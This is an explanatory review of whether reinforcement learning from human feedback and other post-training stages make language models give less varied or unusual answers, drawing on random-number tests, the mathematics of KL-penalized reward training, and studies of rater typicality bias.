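# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models avoid unusual outputs?

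## The disputed claim and the training stages it concerns

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is, draws one, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions instead of just continuing a document. Since the first chatbots appeared, users have complained that answers to the same question are alike and that a request for something unusual often produces a conventional answer. Many people blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write the kind of answer that human judges preferred in side-by-side comparisons. Other researchers blame gaps in the training data, or the similarity of the example answers that developers had the model imitate.

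Random numbers make a simple test because every number in the range is an equally good answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, 200 times. Fair draws would have produced each number about twice, but GPT-4o produced 42 in 78% of the calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it produced 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When the prompt added "Do not pick 42", it most often produced 37 instead, in 52% of calls. Five other model families also each produced one number most often (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of number choice, compared models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned version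 spread its choices less evenly.

Each side in the dispute can offer an explanation for why models answer 42 when asked to pick a random number. If human feedback is the cause, it is because a judge scores each answer by itself, so a model gets no reward for varying its answers. If missing data is the cause, it is because the model's training data contained few numbers drawn fairly at random and a great many that people made up. An explanation based on example answers would start from the fact that whoever writes an example answer to "pick a random number" has to write down one number.

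### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany. All later training is called post-training.

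Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate those answers, using the same prediction objective as before. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

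The RLHF stage needs a second model, the reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people would pick. Then the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty discourages the language model from moving away from its starting probabilities, and a larger penalty coefficient, β, keeps it closer to them. SFT only trains a model on examples of what to write, whereas RLHF also makes the model's own low-scoring answers less probable, so RLHF is the obvious stage to examine for learned avoidance.

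Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, uses the same kind of comparison but skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name for Tülu 3, whose training runs from SFT to preference training to RLVR. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the method famous soon after.

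Current pipelines are more complicated. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model small enough to run on a home computer, describes one. After SFT comes a stage in which the small model writes and a larger model, Muse Spark, supplies the probabilities it should have used. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward based on reward models, automatic checks and task success, so RLHF is one ingredient among several. Meta also built training conversations from outputs collected during Muse Spark's RL and RLHF runs, keeping only those whose reward cleared a threshold. A model that imitates such conversations is imitating the product of reward training, even if it is never trained on a reward itself. This makes the effects of each stage harder to separate than the stage names suggest.

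### Loose use of the term "RLHF"

Much of the argument about RLHF is about post-training in general. Lambert concedes that the term "colloquially has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". The usage goes back to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, which credited RLHF, and to some months in early 2023 when people interested in post-training were mostly interested in RLHF.

This looseness has led to at least one mistake. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" on the forum LessWrong, describing how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer over and over. A later correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explained that OpenAI had trained the model with a different method, which used the same human feedback data but was not technically RLHF. OpenAI describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human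 demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Human preferences therefore shaped the model by determining what it was trained to imitate. Whether this is evidence for or against the claim that RLHF causes collapse depends on which version of the claim is meant.

### The competing accounts

The suppression account holds that reward-based post-training makes models avoid unusual outputs they could produce. Its narrow form attributes this to human feedback. The essayist Gwern is its best-known advocate, and in *Generative AI mode collapse* he describes "a severe loss of 'diversity' or 'creativity'" as a side effect of preference-learning approaches like RLHF. Mode collapse is the usual name for a severe loss of diversity among a model's answers to one prompt. His examples include models that steer non-rhyming poems back towards rhyme and models that cannot produce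 random numbers. He thinks the problem persists because any single answer looks polished, and the sameness shows only across a large collection.

Gwern's version of the claim is somewhat broader than the narrow form, since he names instruction tuning alongside RLHF. He adds that models without RLHF acquire the collapse by training on ChatGPT's output, which is all over the internet. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because any repetitiveness in a model without RLHF can be attributed to training on the output of a model with it.

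The broad form of the suppression account does not depend on human preferences. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the model converges on a few solutions to each problem and neglects other valid ones. On this view, this could happen even with an automatic check that scores all valid solutions equally.

The data-gap account holds instead that models fail on unusual tasks because training did not teach them what the tasks need. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) argue for this account using programming languages that hardly anyone uses. These languages are scarce in pretraining text, and because they have "negligible deployment value", companies have no commercial reason to include them in post-training. Sharma and Chopra also attribute some of the difficulty to the languages' inventors, who made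 them awkward on purpose.

According to the narrow-demonstration account, variety disappears because the example answers in fine-tuning are too uniform, whatever the training method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open family of models with a public checkpoint after each stage. One branch learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two teacher models. The researchers attribute the loss of variety to "completion homogeneity", meaning that the examples resembled each other because so few models had written them, and they conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse. The effect is clearer in board games. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning made models play better but concentrated their play on fewer moves than their accuracy required.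 Training on several equally good moves for each position partly corrected this.

These accounts can all be true of the same model. A company could leave a rare language out of the training data, fine-tune the model on monotonous examples, and then apply a reward that penalizes unusual outputs.

### Lacking a skill and seldom using it

The data-gap account differs most sharply from the others on whether a model lacks the skill to produce unusual outputs, or has the skill but assigns a low probability to the answers that show it.

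A language model's failure to produce something when asked doesn't prove that it can't. Gwern writes in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and uses poetry as his example. Researchers asked ChatGPT for verse in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for not rhyming. They got rhymes and concluded that language models were incapable of imitating him. Gwern suspects the rhymes came from a combination of the way models split words into fragments, which hides their sound, and either RLHF or the raters' tastes. He considers this explanation likely but has no experiment to support it.

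One way to avoid the problem is to ask a model to describe the distribution of answers instead of producing one answer at a time. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to output A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, one letter per call. It output A in all 200 calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible match).

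That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. Survey questions are a better test because the prompt contained no target. GPT-4o's descriptions of how Americans had answered came within 0.22 of the real results, compared with 0.46 when the researchers had it play 100 respondents and pooled the replies. So the model had a good deal of information that its individual answers did not reflect. However, describing a distribution accurately does not show that the model can sample from it, and someone defending "cannot" could still argue that sampling is the ability it lacks.

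When answers are either right or wrong, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance of 128 failures in a row is 0.99^128, or about 0.28, so pass@128 is about 72%. A researcher who asks 128 times would therefore probably get a correct answer from a model that a user who asks once would call incapable.

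Karouzos and colleagues found a milder case of this in grade-school mathematics. The Olmo 3 base model got 56% of single attempts right and the final reasoning model got 93%, but with 16 attempts per problem, every model in the study solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. Post-training made the model more reliable at solving problems that the base model could mostly solve already.

The measure needs some care:

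- The formula applies to one problem at a time. An average success rate of 1% over a hundred problems might mean 1% on each. It might also mean one problem that the model always solves and ninety-nine that it never does, in which case pass@128 stays at 1%.
- A small k proves little about a single problem. Eight failures out of eight are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 31%. Whole sets of problems are more informative. Sharma and Chopra drew eight programs for each of 80 problems in a language called Whitespace, and all 640 failed, for every model they tried. Had each problem carried even a 1% chance, a clean sweep of failures would have had a probability of about 0.2%.
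- A large k lets in luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing reaches a pass@1,024 of 64%.

### Three failures that people run together

Complaints about unadventurous models mix up three problems: low variety across samples, failure to follow unusual instructions, and failure on unfamiliar tasks. An explanation of one may not explain the others.

Low variety is not always a fault. A model that gives the same correct sum every time has done nothing wrong, and some of the diversity that post-training removes consists of mistakes. Variety also differs from steerability, which is how well a model follows an instruction to depart from its default answer. When told not to answer 42, GPT-4o switched to 37, but its answers were still far from random. The rhyming imitations of Whitman are failures of steerability, however varied they are. Variety doesn't guarantee good performance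 either, since a model can write eight different programs in an unfamiliar language, none of which work.

A task is called out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in the training data. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies keep their data private, so Sharma and Chopra use the number of GitHub repositories tagged with a programming language as a proxy. Python has 684,596, Brainfuck (a language with eight commands and a strip of memory) has 2,028, and Shakespeare, in which programs look like plays, has 11. These counts are some evidence of how familiar a language is from pretraining, but much weaker evidence for post-training, where a company can generate as many practice problems as it likes in any language. For that stage, the argument that the rare languages are unfamiliar rests on companies having no commercial motive to train on them.

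### What each account predicts

Some researchers now make separate predictions for each training stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) predicts that SFT will reduce diversity because it narrows a model towards the style of a helpful assistant, and that DPO will reduce it more because its data reflect raters' preference for the familiar. It does not predict whether DPO or RLVR will reduce diversity more. The table below lists what each account predicts when a tuned model fails to give an unusual answer.

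| Account | Base model on the same task | Many repeated samples | Request to describe the answer | Further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, narrow form | Gives the unusual answer more often | Answer turns up, rarely | Succeeds | Human-feedback rewards make the answer rarer; automatic checks need not |
| Suppression, broad form | Gives the unusual answer more often | Answer turns up, rarely | Succeeds | Any reward that pays nothing for variety makes the answer rarer |
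| Data gap | Fails too | Still fails | Fails | Helps only if it gives practice in what is missing |
| Narrow demonstrations | Gives the unusual answer more often | Answer turns up, rarely | Succeeds | Little further loss, since SFT has already done the narrowing |

The last column assumes that the reward is unrelated to the unusual answer. Rewarding that answer directly is a different experiment. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model occasionally does, so direct rewards should quickly restore a suppressed skill, but they can't strengthen a missing one until the model succeeds by chance or someone supplies examples.

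Suppression and narrow demonstrations have the same entries in three of the four columns, so comparing a finished chatbot with its base model cannot distinguish them, however large the difference. Distinguishing them requires the checkpoints in between, or two models whose training differs in only one respect.

The random draws are some evidence against each account. Jang and colleagues ran base models on the same kind of task, and each came closer to the target than its tuned version, which the data-gap account does not predict. One of them, Mistral 7B, was tuned with SFT and no RLHF, according to public descriptions, yet its average error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning. The narrow form of suppression can explain that only with Gwern's point about copying. But all three base models also missed badly on both of the harder targets, those with five options and uneven odds, so some of the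 failure was there before post-training began.

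## What theory says reward training does to unlikely answers

The suppression account is partly a mathematical claim. Reward training has an explicit objective, so we can work out what a perfectly trained model would do and compare it with the model before training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes two ways such training can go wrong, either of which can eliminate variety. The objective may describe a bad model, or training may fail to reach the model the objective describes.

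### The optimum of reward training

Without a KL penalty, the model with the highest average reward gives only the top-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training tries every possible answer, because any probability given to a lower-scoring answer reduces the average. If several answers tie for the top, any division of probability among them earns the same average reward.

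The penalty changes the optimum. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

where Σ means a sum over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as its probabilities move, and β is the penalty coefficient.

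To find the maximum, consider adding a tiny amount of probability to one answer. The objective changes at the rate r(y) − β(ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] + 1). At the maximum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving a little probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would be an improvement. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

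Here exp(x) means e^x, with e about 2.718, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation more formally. Some papers write β for the reciprocal, so the exponent is β times the reward and a large β means a weak penalty. A β of 10 in those papers corresponds to 0.1 here.

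Z cancels when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a usual answer to a prompt 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The table shows the probability of the unusual answer after perfect training.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
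|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer ahead by 0.5 | 6.3% | 0.07% | under 10⁻²⁰% |
| Equal | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Unusual answer ahead by 0.5 | 15% | 94% | over 99.99% |

In the top entry for β = 0.1, the gap divided by β is 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the odds in favour of the usual answer rise from 9 to 1 to about 1,336 to 1. If the same gap favoured the unusual answer, the odds would become about 16 to 1 in favour of that answer.

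The objective favours answers that earn more reward, and nothing in the formula penalizes an answer for being unusual. When β is small, modest differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. A large β preserves more of the starting model's habits, good or bad. At β = 0.1, the unusual answer needs a reward advantage of only 0.22 to become as likely as the usual one, but at β = 1 it needs 2.2.

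Whether 0.5 is a big gap depends on how the reward model expresses human judgements. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the standard form, in which the share of people who prefer the first of two answers is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters prefer the usual answer. With β = 0.1, that modest majority is enough to make a one-in-ten answer rarer than one in a thousand. Without a penalty, training would eliminate the other answer even if only 51% of raters preferred the usual one.

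A model can also stay lopsided when raters are evenly split between two answers. The rewards are then equal, so a model that started at 90% and 10% stays there. Xiao and colleagues stress that even a flawless reward model doesn't fix this, because the imbalance comes from the starting model. When they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, so longer answers tend to be less probable, and an improbable answer might just be a long one.

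### When the objective itself describes a narrow model

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that many of the objectives developers use don't have varied optima, for the two reasons the example illustrated.

The first is that developers often set β very low. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as one that was equally likely before training. The second concerns equal rewards, which are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. The optimal policy then keeps correct answers in their original proportions, whatever β is, so a correct answer that started out rarer than the others stays rarer. Reversing the direction of the divergence, which some researchers had hoped would preserve variety, doesn't change this.

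The paper's title slightly overstates its result. If two correct answers start at 60% and 40% and earn the same reward, the optimum is still 60% and 40%, which is not a collapse. The second reason produces a narrow model only when the starting model was already lopsided. In RLHF, the earlier fine-tuning may have made it lopsided, as the narrow-demonstration account holds.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a fix called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a reward threshold above which answers count as good. The algorithm uses the good answer that is most probable under the starting model as an anchor. Every other good answer y receives the anchor's reward plus β × ln[p₀(anchor)/p₀(y)], so rarer answers get larger bonuses. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and both answers good, the unusual answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22. This exactly cancels its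 disadvantage, so the optimum becomes 50–50.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Under ordinary training with several values of β, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still got the format right.

Results were less dramatic on open-ended questions, the task closest to everyday chatbot use. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods left it at 4.0 and 3.9, and two versions of MARA raised it to 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. Ordinary reward training therefore did not detectably reduce the number of kinds of answer. A separate measure, based on the meanings of the answers, fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under all four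 methods, so MARA did not prevent that drop. MARA also depends on the reward model giving unusual answers high scores, because answers that score below the threshold get no bonus.

### Collapse between equally good answers

In the experiment with 1 and 2, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the starting model's more likely answer, but some settled on 2. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original proportions. Something in the training process must have pushed the model away from the optimum.

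Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how often the model practises each answer. They analyse training that maximizes average reward by small steps. Define an answer's advantage as its reward minus the model's current average reward. They prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

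p(1) × a(1) − p(2) × a(2)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage.

Suppose a model gives a usual correct answer 60% of the time, an unusual correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.7, and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3 (their reward minus the average). But training reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the model produces it, so it reinforces the usual answer by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the unusual one by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The usual answer's lead therefore grows, which increases the difference in reinforcement.

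Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even between answers that earn equal rewards. Their theorem implies a drift towards the answer the model already favours, but the drift stops if every answer the model gives earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, it also slows as mistakes become rare, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of answers that are wrong. The exponential growth they describe requires the advantages to stay roughly constant.

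They also blame the objective itself, which seems to be a mistake, at least for right-or-wrong rewards. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that a model that always gives one correct answer earns the maximum average reward, and so does a model that gives all the correct answers equally often. The collapse comes instead from the way training samples answers and learns from the sample. In the paper's simulations, correct answers started out equally probable, but whichever one happened to turn up more often early on came to dominate. This could explain the runs that settled on 2.

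A KL penalty opposes this drift, because its optimum preserves the original proportions. But many developers have stopped using one. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists GLM-5 and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 as current systems without it. Lambert and his co-workers also dropped it from TMax, a recipe for models that operate a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

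Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the probability of that answer. If two answers have the same original reward but the model gives one a tenth as often, that one gets ten times the reward when it appears. This cancels the advantage common answers have from appearing more often. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 each end up at 50% each, and answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 end up at 67% and 33%.

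One test of inverse probability scaling used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers that a computer can list in full. After ordinary training, Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, found 16% of the valid answers to puzzles about cause and effect, 32% for three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% for Boolean logic. With inverse probability scaling, it found 44%, 90% and 61%. These are big improvements over ordinary training, but the comparison doesn't show how many answers the model would have found before training.

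The method is harder to apply to ordinary writing because it estimates an answer's probability by counting how often the answer appears in a small batch. Two essays are almost never identical, so a developer would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer. Proportionality could also lead the model to give mediocre answers often, because a mediocre answer worth half as much as the best one gets half as much probability, and there may be a great many mediocre answers.

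### Small probabilities and missing answers

The usual reply to predictions of collapse is that the KL penalty rules it out. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which describes a system where one model writes subtly wrong reasoning steps and another learns to catch them. They argue that as long as the starting model gives every possible output some probability, the optimum does too.

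That is correct, since exp(r/β) is never zero, but the probability can still be negligible. An answer that starts at 10%, with a reward 0.1 lower than the other answer's and β at 0.001, ends with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If a billion people each asked a billion times, it would almost certainly never appear. Even at the less extreme 0.07% from the table, a user who asks 100 times has only a 7% chance of seeing the unusual answer at least once.

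This makes it harder to tell a suppressed skill from a missing one by repeated sampling. If an answer is severely suppressed, no feasible number of samples will distinguish it from one the model could never give.

Lochab and colleagues point out that if training samples K answers per prompt, an answer with a probability far below 1/K usually won't be sampled, so it won't be reinforced, however good it is. Its probability still falls as the sampled answers become more likely.

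Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens under GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt. If all the sampled answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Let N be the number of samples, μ the probability of a correct answer, and τ the probability of a correct answer of some rare kind. The chance that the model learns from a batch that doesn't contain the rare kind is

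(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one in a hundred of all its answers is correct in an unusual way. With 8 samples, there is a 92% chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers but no unusual correct one. With 2 samples the chance is only 49%, because often both are correct or both are incorrect. With 512 samples it falls to 0.6%, because the unusual answer almost always appears. Intermediate sample sizes are therefore the worst for unusual answers, and developers with limited computing budgets tend to use them.

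Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with 8 samples per prompt, giving less weight to prompts the model already answered well. Its average pass@256 in mathematics was 70.3%, compared with 64.1% under standard GRPO. The collapse therefore seems to be partly a side effect of drawing few samples per prompt, and developers can reduce it without changing what they reward.

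### What the theory leaves open

The formula converts rewards into probabilities, so its effect on unusual answers depends on how those answers are rewarded. RLHF should suppress them, as in the example, if human raters have a typicality bias, and make them more likely if raters prefer surprising answers. Automatic checks don't score answers on how typical they are, so the case that RLVR suppresses unusual answers rests mostly on how often the starting model gives each answer and on chance in sampling.

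It is also unclear how close real training gets to the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A model whose training stops early has not reached the optimum, so calculations with factors of 10⁴³ may barely apply to it. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own answers.

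Training in rounds can also move a model further from its starting point than the chosen β suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers resetting the penalty at the start of each round so that it measures distance from the latest model. In theory, k rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore lower the unusual answer's probability from 10% to about 1 in 29 million. In the experiments, however, the two procedures produced different models, and resetting the penalty achieved a significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

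*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a LessWrong post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, argues that standard training would make a model choose cookies every time if cookies earned a reward of 11 and pizza earned 10. Turner drafted the argument believing that RLHF was responsible for mode collapse in language models. In a note, he said that evidence had since made him think RLHF was less responsible, although he still considered the analysis correct under its assumptions.

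The formula also treats each training prompt separately, with no term for how a reward on one prompt affects answers to another. A model rewarded for rhyming verse might or might not become worse at writing unrhymed verse on request, depending on how the network generalizes. Under the formula, training cannot create a missing skill. If a correct program in an obscure language starts with a probability of 10⁻¹², a reward advantage of 1 at β = 0.1 multiplies that by about 22,000, and the program is still too rare for anyone to see.

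## Whether human raters favour familiar answers

The narrow form of the suppression account is true only if raters score unusual answers lower than equally good usual ones. Psychology gives some reason to expect this. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before (the mere-exposure effect), and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting preference "typicality bias" and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse.

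### Measuring the pull of familiarity

Familiar answers may also be better, so a preference for them alone wouldn't prove a bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked which answer in each pair was rated more helpful.

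To measure familiarity, they used the probabilities that a base model gives to each answer, which are high for ordinary writing. They took the logarithm of the probability of each fragment and averaged it over the answer, then fitted the equation

reward = true quality + α × log-probability

where α measures the bias and is zero if raters don't care about familiarity. The estimate was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In practical terms, when one answer was more familiar than the other by one standard deviation, it won about 59% of the time. That is a modest preference, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for it.

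Quality is a more likely confounder. Two answers can be equally correct but differ in clarity or completeness, and a garbled answer deserves a low rating and also has a low probability. Length could matter too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that long answers are overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and that reward models rely on several overlapping cues of this kind. Long answers often have a higher average log-probability because later fragments are easier to predict from earlier ones, so part of α may be a preference for length.

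Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These datasets mostly lacked separate correctness ratings, so the comparison can't distinguish a preference for familiarity from a preference for quality. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers.

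### How a small bias becomes a large one

The optimum of reward training multiplies each answer's starting probability p₀(y) by exp(reward/β). If the reward includes α × ln p₀(y), part of that factor is exp(α × ln p₀(y)/β), which equals p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

p(y) = p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β) / Z

where q(y) is the answer's true quality and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

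Unbiased raters would leave the earlier 90/10 split between a usual answer and an equally good unusual one unchanged. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the starting probabilities become 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to 98.8% and 1.2%. If α is twice β, the unusual answer's probability falls to 0.14%. The unusual answer can still become as likely as the usual one if it is good enough, but rater bias increases the quality advantage it needs. At β = 0.1, that advantage is 0.22 without bias and 0.44 when α = 0.1.

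This formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per fragment, so their α must be converted first. For two answers of 200 fragments each, a bonus of 0.57 on the average is a bonus of only about 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, and the unusual answer falls from 10% to about 9.5%. Without the conversion, the exponent would be 6.7, and the unusual answer would fall from 10% to about one in 2.5 million.

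The bias can still be harmful, because long answers usually differ in total probability by far more than a factor of nine. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in familiarity corresponded to about 0.35 of reward, which multiplies the odds by about 33 at β = 0.1. So the formula predicts a strong effect on a strangely written essay and almost none on the choice between two essays of similar probability.

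All of this is still a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare a model trained on the original ratings with one trained on ratings with the bias removed. That comparison would have shown how much of the collapse the bias causes.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would also capture their preference for familiar answers. Their own results suggest that this preference doesn't always make models more repetitive than people. They compared programs written by four small instruction-tuned models with human solutions to the same problems. Some models repeated themselves more than the human programmers did and others less, with similarity ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level.

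### Audits of reward models and automated judges

Other researchers have looked for a preference for familiar answers in reward models, because such a preference among raters would affect training only if the reward model learned it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten public reward models. They used each one to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

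More common English words scored higher in eight of the ten models when the question was about the "greatest" thing ever, in all ten for "best" and in seven for "worst". Common words may be more cheerful, so Christian and colleagues then controlled for each word's emotional tone. The effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They describe it as surviving the adjustment, which overstates the result for "best". Rare words could also score very well, and one model's highest-scoring answers included "felicity" and "sonder".

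Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from pretraining, because developers build reward models from language models that have already learned which words are common. If they are right, some of the bias doesn't come from the raters, and hiring raters with more adventurous tastes wouldn't remove that part.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models favour the style of a particular language model. It correlates an answer's reward with its probability under that language model, after subtracting the median score from a panel of other language models. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation was about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. The effect looks much weaker than typicality bias, but this is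 not a test of that bias. An answer that was highly probable under every language model would score near zero, so the subtraction removes most of what Zhang and colleagues were trying to measure.

The same audit found that reward models can acquire biases their raters never had. An older model favoured long answers, as human raters often do. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

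Developers also use language models as judges, and these seem to favour familiar answers too. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that AI critics were more likely to call a mathematical solution wrong when its wording was improbable to them. The analysis grouped solutions into ten probability bands and fitted a line through them, which hides how much individual judgements vary. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared individual judgements about answers in different languages and found only modest correlations, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between how surprising an answer was to the judge and how much the judge preferred it. When English and Chinese answers were equally surprising, the judge still tended to favour the English ones.

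Some evidence suggests that people prefer novel text to familiar text for some tasks. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) reports a survey that asked people whether they would choose a safe or a novel quotation when several were suitable, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (novel). The average was 4.4 for fiction, but no higher than 3 for medical writing. People who say they like novelty may still pick the familiar option when they see two answers side by side. Even so, a single α for a whole dataset could hide a strong preference for familiar medical advice and a weak or reversed one for stories.

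### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. Instead of asking the model for one joke about coffee, for example, the user asks for five, along with the probability of each. In one version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a well-worn joke when the user asks for one joke, but a list of different jokes when the user asks for five with probabilities.

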